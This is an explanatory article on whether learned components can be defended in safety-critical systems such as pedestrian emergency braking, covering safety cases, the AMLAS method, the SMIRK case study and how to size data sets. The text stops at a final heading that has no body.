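# Machine learning in safety-critical systems: when its use can be defended

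## Safety-critical systems and why learned software is hard to approve

A system is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, hospital ventilators and car brakes. Engineers have become very good at building these systems. According to 2022 airline industry figures cited in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a person who took a commercial jet flight every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. That record depends on parts whose behaviour was specified in advance and independently checked.

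In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes out the rules that the finished model follows. A part made this way is called a learned component. Developers already use learned components in driving systems, medical imaging and avionics. People still disagree about whether it is defensible to use them for tasks in which an error can kill, and about what a developer must show first.

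Most of what follows uses the example of a car that must brake for pedestrians. A camera sends images to a neural network (a layered model with millions or billions of adjustable numbers), which outputs the position of each person it detects. Conventional code then applies the brakes.

### Hazard, risk and the limits of use

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the car not braking for a person in its path. The driver may still react in time, or the pedestrian may jump clear. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The same weakness in the network may cause the car to fail to detect a pedestrian at walking pace in a car park or at 60 km/h, but the harm would be much more severe at the higher speed.

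Engineers cannot eliminate risk. The National Academies committee, adapting an international guide for writers of safety standards, therefore counts a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. Engineering alone cannot determine that level. The same aircraft can face different limits in commercial and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted more risk than anyone would accept from an aircraft today. The risk that remains after all safety measures are in place is called the residual risk. When engineers go to a regulator, they claim that this risk is tolerable.

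Any such claim holds only under stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the places, weather, speeds and users the system is designed for. For the car, it might be city streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and by night, without snow. If the designers cannot show that the car brakes reliably in snow, they can exclude snow from the domain and make a narrower claim.

### How engineers work without machine learning

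Suppose the braking system contained only a radar and hand-written code. The engineers would begin with hazard analysis, listing the ways the braking function could cause harm. It might fail to brake for a person, or brake hard for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind. They would estimate the likelihood and consequences of each hazard, choose safeguards, and write safety requirements, for instance that braking must start within a stated fraction of a second once a person is within a stated distance. Then they would design and code the system to meet those requirements.

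The team then checks that the product meets its requirements (verification) and that it is fit for its purpose (validation). Validation also tests the requirements themselves. If they cover only people who are standing, a car that ignores somebody lying in the road can pass verification, but good validation should catch the mistake. Maintenance, monitoring and a record of every change continue for as long as the system is in use. The National Academies committee lays out the whole sequence in eight steps. Engineers usually draw it as a V, with requirements and design down the left side, code at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right side.

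Aviation is especially strict. Developers of airborne software commonly work to a standard called DO-178C. The testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems explains that, under this standard, all source code must trace to a low-level requirement, and each low-level requirement must trace to a higher one, up to the requirements of the whole system. Developers also measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised, and they remove dead code. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, describes one such measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to exercise the conditions that contribute to each decision in the program. This approach is reasonable, because if every line exists for a known reason and tests have exercised it, there are few places left where the software could behave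 unexpectedly.

How much of this work a team must do depends on the harm a failure could cause. Aviation software has levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains. Level E needs no testing, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*; level D needs tests against the requirements, and higher levels also require the tests to cover the code. Other industries use safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as a possible example of level 1 and electronic flight controls as an example of level 4.

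For aircraft systems there are numbers as well. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pairs each class of failure with a ceiling on its average probability per flight hour. These are the pairings in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) |
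| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure means one failure in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flying. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it came from dividing an overall safety goal among possible failures. The goal was less than one accident per ten million hours from all systems together, and a large aircraft was assumed to have about a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident.

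FAA guidance requires designers to assume that any single element can fail, however unlikely, and to show that the failure would not be catastrophic. The agency also concedes that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, because nobody can determine all their states or run enough tests. For these systems it accepts "development assurance", meaning planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the possible harm is greater. A good part of the safety case for conventional software therefore depends on how people built it, and machine learning disrupts that part.

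### What changes when a component is learned

When a car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians, programmers cannot break the requirement "detect pedestrians" down into steps they could code, because nobody can define a pedestrian by pixel values. The developers instead supply thousands of images in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. The National Academies committee concludes that for a learned component, the training examples *are* the specification. This specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input, and it can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. For example, if an annotator forgets to draw a box around someone, the omission amounts to an instruction to ignore that person. Tambon and colleagues describe the change as a move from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules, but training infers them from data, so the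 data and the learning process are now part of the specification.

Learned software also makes traceability harder. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, layer after layer, and a single test image can exercise nearly all of it. Running every line in a test is therefore little evidence that the car will brake. The behaviour depends on the learned numbers, and no engineer can trace an individual number to a requirement. The National Academies committee considers it impossible to find errors or gaps in coverage by inspecting the inside of a large model.

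Training also usually leaves some errors in a model. It reduces a "loss", a score of the mistakes the model makes on its examples, but rarely to zero, and even a model with zero loss on its training images may fail on a new one. Mathematicians have proved limits on such errors, but the proofs rely on assumptions that don't hold in real use. Some errors come from shortcuts, where the model relies on a cue that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, so it could mistake a dog in snow for a bear.

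The National Academies committee compares the 97 percent accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ for safety-critical systems. The comparison is a little loose because the classifier's errors are measured per image, while the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from aviation and is measured in failures per hour of flight. A car's camera takes many images each second, so one missed frame need not mean a missed pedestrian (though a person who is hard to see in one frame is probably hard to see in the next). Tolerable risk also varies by use, so not every system needs to meet the aviation figure. Even allowing for these differences, a component that errs on a few images in a hundred is far less reliable than anything a safety engineer would use without safeguards.

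Standards written around malfunctions also fit such errors badly, because a network that overlooks a pedestrian in heavy rain is still doing what training made it do. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448 ("safety of the intended functionality"), for hazards that arise without any fault. Tambon and colleagues reviewed an early version and thought it a useful step, but found no strict criteria in it for weaknesses typical of machine learning, such as poor behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

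### Distribution shift

A learned component performs best on inputs that resemble its training data. Its performance usually drops under distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies committee describes a drone controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, the human champions easily outperformed it.

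The National Academies committee names three causes. The simplest is a gap in the training data, as when the car's operational design domain includes night driving in rain but the developers collected most of their images on dry afternoons. Keeping the car within that domain does not help, because the gap lies inside it. A network trained on clear pictures of stop signs has the same problem with signs in harsh conditions.

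Simulation is another cause. Developers cannot have children run in front of test cars, so they simulate such scenes. A simulated child differs from a real one in ways that nobody has noticed and that may affect the network's output.

The remaining cause is a change in how common each situation is, which can raise the error rate even when the training data covers every situation. Training lowers the overall error rate partly through changes that reduce mistakes on common cases but increase them on rare ones. Suppose that wheelchair users make up a tiny share of the pedestrians in the training images and that the network detects them less reliably. This barely affects its average score. But if a car using the network operates around a rehabilitation hospital, where wheelchair users are common, the error rate rises, although the network has not changed and its training data included wheelchairs.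 The same problem often occurs in medicine, for example when a veterans' hospital installs an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients.

### The National Academies' verdict

The National Academies report is the fullest official account of these difficulties. The National Academies are private institutions that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. They convened a committee, funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy and led by George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, with members from other universities and from companies including IBM and Microsoft. National Academies staff gave the committee a list of questions: which measures of trustworthiness carry over to systems with learned components, how to test a system whose model nobody can read, what assurances are possible, and how the robustness of current models compares with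 that of systems already certified. The committee could issue findings but no recommendations. It worked from what was known at the end of 2024 and left out cybersecurity and most of the human operator's role. Leaving out the operator matters for cars that rely on a driver to step in.

In Finding 3-8, its central technical judgement, the National Academies committee wrote that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events and don't guarantee that a component will work equally well in all the conditions it meets. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that committee member Thomas Dietterich traced this to a difference in aims. Machine learning researchers have mostly worked on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially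 where a mistake means hitting somebody. Raising the average does not address the finding if the improvement comes from easy conditions, such as driving on a dry afternoon.

The finding applies to components, but regulators approve whole systems. The committee wants developers to redesign learned components so that they keep a verified accuracy throughout their domain. But it also describes the immediate task as building systems that reach the required failure rate even though their learned components cannot, for instance by adding radar that still works when the camera's object recognition fails. A car with an imperfect neural network can be acceptably safe if something else catches enough of the network's mistakes.

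### Why use learned components at all

For some tasks, conventional software is not a good alternative to machine learning. Engineers spent years hand-designing the visual features that a computer could use to recognise objects. Deep learning instead trains many-layered networks to find such features automatically. According to the National Academies committee, it cut the error rate on ImageNet from 26 percent to less than 3 percent. A pedestrian detector made of hand-written rules would be far easier to trace to its requirements, but it would probably miss more pedestrians.

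The other reason is the harm that people and older systems already do. Human drivers kill pedestrians, and a regulator who refuses a safer system allows deaths it would have prevented. The National Academies committee points to shortages of skilled medical staff and to factory robots that could spare workers hazardous exposure. This argument has force only if the system is better on the roads or wards where it will be used. A better overall record can also hide a trade-off that many people would reject, such as a car that hits fewer pedestrians in total but more of those in wheelchairs. The comparison with human drivers is therefore a reason to examine the evidence for a system closely, but not to approve it without that evidence.

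In the usual argument for approval, set out in a document called a safety case, developers accept that the learned component will make mistakes. The argument rests on three conditions. The training and test data must cover the situations the system will meet within its operational design domain, including rare and dangerous ones. The developers must control how they build the model and every later change to it. While the system runs, separate safeguards must check the component's performance and limit the damage when it makes a mistake. Developers argue that if all three conditions are met, the residual risk can be tolerable even where the component alone would never be approved.

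## How the safety argument for a learned component is built

A safety case has to set out this argument so that somebody else can check each step. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

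### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in its path". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge. Suppose a report shows that the network found the pedestrian in 99 percent of 10,000 test images. This supports the claim only if the images resemble the streets where the car will drive, and if the car can still stop in time when the network misses one image in a hundred. The report doesn't establish either point, so the developers have to argue for both.

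A safety case also needs context and assumptions. Context specifies the conditions under which a claim holds, most importantly the operational design domain. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, for instance that the brakes respond when the software sends a signal. Another team usually has to prove it in another part of the case.

Engineers often draw all this as a tree, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim stands at the top. Beneath it comes a strategy, which explains how the authors break the claim into smaller ones, and the branches continue until each ends in evidence. A small tree for the car might look like this:

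- Claim: the car brakes for pedestrians in its path.
  - Context: city streets, up to 50 km/h, no snow.
  - Assumption: the brakes respond to the software's signal.
  - Strategy: argue separately about detecting the pedestrian and stopping in time.
    - Claim: the network detects pedestrians early enough. Evidence: results on images that played no part in training.
    - Claim: the car stops within the remaining distance. Evidence: braking tests on a track.

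The drawing makes a missing branch easy to spot, but a tree with every branch filled in can still be wrong. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, distinguishes confidence in the context, in the evidence and in the inference. The description of the streets where the car will drive might leave out tunnels, or annotators might have mislabelled the test images. Even if both are fine, the inference can fail, because good results on single images don't prove that the car will stop. Those writing the safety argument can mark such points on the tree and attach a further argument that the remaining doubt is too small to matter.

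### The AMLAS method

Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, designed AMLAS to show what the tree should contain when one component is learned. They had in mind mainly models that developers train on labelled examples before deployment. The method has six stages, and each ends with a piece of the safety case:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
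| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and the results of checking them | The model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's |
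| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; separate development, internal test and verification data | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model, a log of its development, internal test results | The model and the way developers trained it are sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results and a log of the tests | The model satisfies each of its requirements |
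| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's safety requirements; realistic operating scenarios | Results of testing the whole system; a log of erroneous behaviour | The system meets its safety requirements with the model installed |

The scoping stage establishes how much the system's safety depends on the learned component. If the car also has a radar that can trigger the brakes, or an attentive driver, the network's requirements can be looser.

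The second stage turns "detect pedestrians" into something developers can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of finding any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. They require targets for both performance and robustness, which is the model's ability to handle inputs somewhat different from its training data, such as other lighting or a person in an unusual pose. A single score is not enough, because some mistakes matter more than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph.

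The method has four headings for data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6 percent of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too. The verification data must never influence training, because otherwise a good result might mean only that the developers had tuned the model to the test.

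In the tree, test evidence from the fifth stage directly supports the claim that the model satisfies its requirements. The arguments about data and training support that claim indirectly, by giving reasons to trust the tests. They correspond to the development assurance that regulators already ask for in conventional software.

AMLAS also starts from the large assumption that somebody has analysed the system's hazards correctly and derived the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave that work to the safety case for the whole system. A developer could therefore complete all six stages without noticing a hazard that the hazard analysis had missed.

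### SMIRK, from hazard to evidence

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, together with a complete safety case. The work followed a two-year project between Swedish researchers and companies. They built the safety case using AMLAS, which requires 34 documents and data sets. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

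When the radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision. If it is less than four seconds, the current camera image goes to YOLOv5, a freely available object detector with about 7.5 million parameters in this version. If YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes at full power only if the detection passes both checks.

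In a workshop, the project team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

The main safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team wrote separate requirements for missed pedestrians (the "if") and ghost braking (the "only if"), then added numerical limits, mostly adapted from earlier research. SMIRK may miss the pedestrian in up to 7 percent of images within 50 m, but it may produce at most one false positive per thousand images within 80 m. The 7 percent miss rate is less alarming than it sounds because the camera takes ten images a second, and another requirement is that 99 percent of five-image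 sequences contain no more than one miss.

The operational design domain covers only single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must be upright, so the requirements do not cover anyone sitting or lying on the road.

Twenty data requirements follow from this, under the same four headings as in AMLAS. For example, the images must show upright pedestrians from every angle and at distances from 10 to 100 m. The team scripted 4,928 scenes with eight simulated people, plus 100 scenes with simple objects such as cones and cubes. No person appeared in more than one dataset. The training data contained three adults in casual or business clothes, the internal test data contained two others, and the verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction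 worker. Engineers who had not helped develop the model verified it.

The second network is an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks at runtime for inputs unlike the training data. It is an autoencoder, which compresses the picture of the detected object to 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from them. Since it has learned to do this only with familiar pictures, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and SMIRK rejects the object if the copy differs too much from the original. The team switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 m because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at that range.

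These are the results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

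Without the monitor, the detector breaks the limit on false positives. With it, the number of false positives within 80 m falls from 330 to 23, but the number of missed pedestrians rises from 210 to 2,972. (Some of the false positives are distant children around whom the detector drew a poor box, and braking for them would be right.)

Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements is open to doubt, because they give the limit on repeated misses as 1 percent in their requirements but 3 percent in their results. SMIRK with its monitor has a rate of 2.3 percent, which meets only the 3 percent limit.

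The monitor also rejects some people far more often than others, which the averages don't show. With the monitor on, misses of the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87, while misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, presumably because he looked least like the three people in the training data. All of the extra misses occurred within 50 m. The paper does not say how many images show him at that range, but each simulated person took part in the same scripted scenes, so his share is probably about a third. That would put his miss rate between 8 and 9 percent, above the 7 percent limit that the average comfortably meets. The team checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but published no such check for the construction worker, even though road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

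SMIRK did better in tests of the whole system. The team chose 25 pedestrian scenes from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. The car began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards the car, which hit her at almost its full 16 m/s. The car never braked for a simple object. But the construction worker appears in only four of the pedestrian scenes, too few to rule out a problem that affects perhaps one image in twelve. Also, once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it from then on.

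Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A simulated road contains only what somebody scripts, so the simulations include very few things that the detector could mistake for a person. Every simulated pedestrian has the same radar signature. The team did not work out systematically how the case would carry over to a real car, and they expect the parts on data and deployment to change most. The companies were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of which partner had done what, and the team accepts that this weakens the work. The safety case was large even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather.

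### The three conditions as premises

The usual argument's three conditions (coverage, control and runtime checks) are a condensed version of what AMLAS and similar methods have in common. Taken as premises, they lead to the conclusion that uncaught hazardous errors will be rare enough. To see how rare, one can use the law of total probability, which means dividing all situations into groups that don't overlap, finding the chance of an error in each group, and adding up the results. Take as the unit one occasion on which a pedestrian steps into the car's path. Then:

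P(uncaught hazardous error) = P(outside domain) · h_out + P(inside but uncovered) · h_unc + Σᵢ P(i) · eᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)

Here h_out is the chance that an occasion outside the domain ends in an uncaught hazardous error, and h_unc is the same chance for occasions inside the domain that the data do not represent. The sum at the end runs over the covered scenarios. For each scenario i, P(i) is how often it occurs, eᵢ is the component's error rate, and dᵢ is the share of those errors that the safeguards catch.

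Suppose, using invented numbers, that one occasion in 10,000 falls outside the domain and a tenth of these end in an uncaught error. This adds 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ to the probability of an uncaught error per occasion. Another one in 1,000 is inside the domain but uncovered, and 5 percent of these end in an uncaught error, which adds 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining occasions, nearly all of the total, are covered. On these, the network errs once in 1,000 times and the safeguards miss 1 percent of the errors, which adds about 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. The total is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or one uncaught error in roughly 14,000 occasions.

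Most of that total comes from uncovered situations, even though they make up only a thousandth of all occasions. Making the network ten times more accurate on covered scenarios would reduce the total by only 13 percent, while halving the share of uncovered situations would reduce it by more than a third. Tests on covered scenarios can measure eᵢ but not h_unc, so in this example the largest term is also one of the hardest to measure.

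Control has no term of its own in the formula, but without it the developers could not justify using their measured values, because retraining the network after the tests may change every eᵢ and dᵢ. Lee and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for applications built on another company's language model, which that company may update outside the application owner's control. Keeping the pieces connected seems difficult in general. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how developers put principles such as safety and accountability into practice in machine learning systems. They found that existing tools rarely link monitoring results from operation to the records of how developers built the model.

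The analyst should also do the calculation separately for each hazard. SMIRK's monitor removed 307 of the 330 false positives within 80 m, so d was about 0.93 for that kind of error. But the same monitor multiplied the number of missed pedestrians by 14. No value of d between 0 and 1 can represent an increase in errors, so the analyst has to add the monitor's own mistakes to eᵢ. A safety case that counted only the removed false positives would overstate how much the monitor improves safety.

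### Two ways of joining the evidence

Developers still have to decide how test results, data checks and monitors together support one conclusion. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, approaches this by asking how a failure happens. Suppose few people in the training images carry umbrellas. This cause leaves the network with a weakness, which Burton calls an insufficiency. The weakness has no effect until someone with an umbrella steps into the road (the triggering condition) and the network gives a wrong output (the error). If later processing, such as a plausibility check, does not compensate, the error becomes a failure and the car may act unsafely.

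Developers can intervene at each link by collecting more images with umbrellas, running tests aimed at that weakness, or adding a check that runs while the car is driving. They can also trace a failure found in testing back to its cause.

Burton states the goal as a contract under which any input that satisfies certain assumptions must produce an output that satisfies certain guarantees. Because nobody can prove this for every possible input to a realistic system, Burton replaces it with a probability. The guarantees must hold for at least an agreed share of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the domain. In practice, developers count failures in a sample, which treats all inputs as equally likely, but nobody knows the true frequencies for something as complex as traffic. Burton concludes that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough, and makes it one of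 four categories of evidence. Others cover the effects of the model's weaknesses and the measures that operate during use. If the combined argument remains unconvincing, the developers have to repeat the process, and Burton expects that many applications will need a narrower domain or a function that is available less often.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) try to quantify more of the argument in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. In their invented example, a component recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability that it overlooks a sign without giving a warning must be at most 0.002, and the developers want 99.99 percent statistical confidence. If nothing else mattered, they could test the component on 100,000 images of stop signs and would need fewer than 149 misses. This limit is lower than the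 200 misses that correspond to a rate of 0.002 because the sample might happen to be easy.

Kläs and colleagues then add complications one by one. Each changes the failure rate that the tests may show, after allowing for statistical uncertainty:

| Added to the calculation | Assumed size | Highest failure rate allowed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but testing | – | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the domain | 0.05% of uses, all of which fail | 0.0015 |
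| A monitor for the component's failures | Catches 30% of them | 0.0021 |
| A GPS check for leaving Germany | Catches 49.5% of uses outside the domain | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels in the test data | 0.1% of images | 0.0015 |

Several of these values are deliberately cautious. The monitor in the example caught 85 of 200 failures (42.5 percent), but the calculation uses only 30 percent because the sample is small. Kläs and colleagues also treat every wrong label as if it hid a real failure. The example assumes a network that misses about 0.2 percent of signs, and that network no longer passes once the wrong labels are included.

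The calculation is useful because it shows whether a strength in one place makes up for a weakness in another. Burton's causal chain doesn't show this, but it is better for working out what to fix. Kläs and colleagues pair the calculation with a separate argument that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The accuracy of the result depends on the estimates used, some of which come largely from experts. One cautious approach is to assume that the component always fails outside its domain, which means setting h_out to 1 in the formula above. With the earlier invented numbers, this raises the total from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 16 × 10⁻⁵, and use outside the domain replaces uncovered situations as the largest contribution. A developer deciding where to spend money could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on a value that nobody has measured.

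Kläs and colleagues are similarly careful about monitors. They accept a numerical estimate for the GPS check, since developers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably GPS detects the crossing. They also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but consider it questionable to count their effect in the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of inputs from outside the domain to test them on. The same objection applies to SMIRK's monitor. It rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification data, but this is weak evidence that it would reject a deer or a fallen branch.

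The biggest gap in the method remains situations inside the domain that the data do not cover. Kläs and colleagues require test data that represent the domain, but they quantify only one data problem, wrong labels, and leave biased and incomplete data sets for later work. Until someone can estimate how much of the domain the data miss, developers have no well-founded value for P(inside but uncovered).

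## Showing that the data cover the situations the system will meet

Many developers of learned components combine as many existing data sources as they can find, including data collected for other purposes. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, points out that this does not guarantee that the data cover the operational domain. If a car spends much of its time in conditions that the data cover poorly, its error rate there can be arbitrarily high.

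Safety engineers would rather decide what data they need and then collect them. The National Academies committee describes one way of doing this, called scenario-driven development. For the car that brakes for pedestrians, the steps would be roughly these:

1. List the dimensions of variation, meaning the ways in which one situation can differ from another, such as light, weather, distance, clothing and posture.
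2. Build a scenario catalogue that divides the whole operational design domain into situations, for example turning right across a crossing while somebody is on it. The catalogue should also include any deliberate attacks that the system must withstand.
3. Collect some trial data, then set an accuracy target and estimate the amount of data needed for each scenario.
4. Collect and label the images, train the network, and measure its errors in each scenario separately.
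5. Collect more data wherever the network misses its target, and repeat.

If each type of case has its own target, good results on common cases can't offset poor results on rare ones. Developers can also set stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. The miss rate needs to be lower for a child who runs out from between parked cars than for an adult standing 80 m away, and developers can train the network with a heavier penalty for missing the child.

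In Finding 3-4, the National Academies committee concluded that developers need to specify a learned component by the amount of its training data and the ways those data must vary. It added that they need new tools to do this. The committee noted that few public data sets exist for safety-critical applications. It wants more, divided into scenarios, with an estimate of how severe the harm could be in each.

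### Complete data and representative data

Data are complete if every relevant case is present. They are representative if the cases occur in about the same proportions as they will in use. It is hard for one data set to be both.

If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a representative set of 100,000 pedestrian images will include about 100 wheelchair users. That may be too few to train a network on, and it is too few to measure a low error rate, because a network that misses 2 percent of wheelchair users would miss only about two of the 100. Developers who want a car to brake for all pedestrians will therefore add thousands more images of wheelchair users.

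But the enriched set gives a misleading estimate of overall risk. If wheelchair users make up 5 percent of the pedestrians in the test, and the network misses 2 percent of them but only 0.1 percent of other pedestrians, its overall miss rate in the test is 0.195 percent. On the road, where wheelchair users are much rarer, it would be about 0.102 percent. The test therefore overstates the overall miss rate, while a test with too many easy cases would understate it.

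Training a system to be safe mainly requires data that cover all the situations it will meet, while estimating its risk requires data in which each situation appears as often as it does in real use, or a correction that weights each result by how often the case occurs. Realistic proportions also matter when developers calibrate a network's confidence, so that answers given with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. The National Academies committee says that calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely match what the system will encounter.

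### Counting combinations

Suppose the developers describe pedestrian scenes by ten factors with five values each. This gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenes, far more than anyone could film. Combinatorial testing reduces the number needed by assuming that most failures depend on only a few factors at once, such as dark clothing at night. The developers then make sure that every pair of values from different factors, or every group of three, appears in at least one scene.

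Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values. The same factors form 120 groups of three with 125 combinations each, which makes 15,000 triples.

| What the scenes must include | How many there are | Minimum number of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | At least 25 |
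| Every triple of values | 15,000 | At least 125 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

Few scenes are needed because each one contains 45 pairs. No set for these ten factors can be smaller than 25 scenes, since any two factors have 25 combinations and a scene shows only one of them. Exactly 25 is also impossible, because every pair would then have to appear exactly once. Each scene would share each of its ten values with four other scenes, and these would all have to be different scenes, since one that shared two values would repeat a pair. That would take 40 other scenes, and there are only 24. A few dozen scenes are still enough to cover all the pairs. Borg and colleagues used this method to choose the 25 pedestrian scenes for their tests of SMIRK.

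Covering every pair still leaves a lot out. A set of 50 scenes contains at most 6,000 of the 15,000 triples, so it could easily omit a child in dark clothes in the rain. One scene per pair also gives little information about error rates. If the network misses one wheelchair user in ten at dusk, it has a 90 percent chance of passing a single test. The values are coarse too, because "rain" might mean drizzle or a cloudburst. And the count excludes any factor that nobody listed.

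### How much data a scenario needs

Developers can estimate how much data they need from a learning curve, which plots a network's accuracy against the number of training examples. The National Academies committee notes that these curves often follow regular scaling laws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network misses 8 percent of pedestrians in some scenario after training on 1,000 images and 4 percent after 10,000. If every tenfold increase in images halves the miss rate, reaching 1 percent requires a million images, and reaching 0.1 percent requires about two billion.

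It is impractical to collect two billion labelled images of children stepping out from behind parked cars. The committee therefore treats the accuracy target as a compromise between the cost of data, the remaining error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. Beyond some point, adding a radar is cheaper than collecting more data.

Learning curves can also flatten. More examples reduce the errors that come from a lack of data, but other errors come from noisy sensors, inconsistent labels or things the camera can't see, such as a person behind a van. If the curve has flattened, the developers should look at the camera, the labels or the design of the system before they pay for more of the same images.

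There is a theoretical way to size a data set as well. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, sets it out in a few steps. Suppose that training chooses a model from a finite collection of |H| models, and that the chosen model makes no mistakes on m independent examples. A bad model, with a true error rate above ε, would get all m examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one bad model in the collection does so is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this below a small number δ, the developers need

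m > (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The detector in SMIRK has about 7.5 million adjustable numbers. With 32 bits for each, there are 2^240,000,000 possible models, and ln|H| is about 166 million. For an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives a minimum of 166 billion images. Practical detectors are trained on far fewer, so this minimum is far too high to be a useful guide here. The formula also assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A learning curve is more practical, but any value read off it beyond the last measurement is an extrapolation.

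### Searching for hard cases

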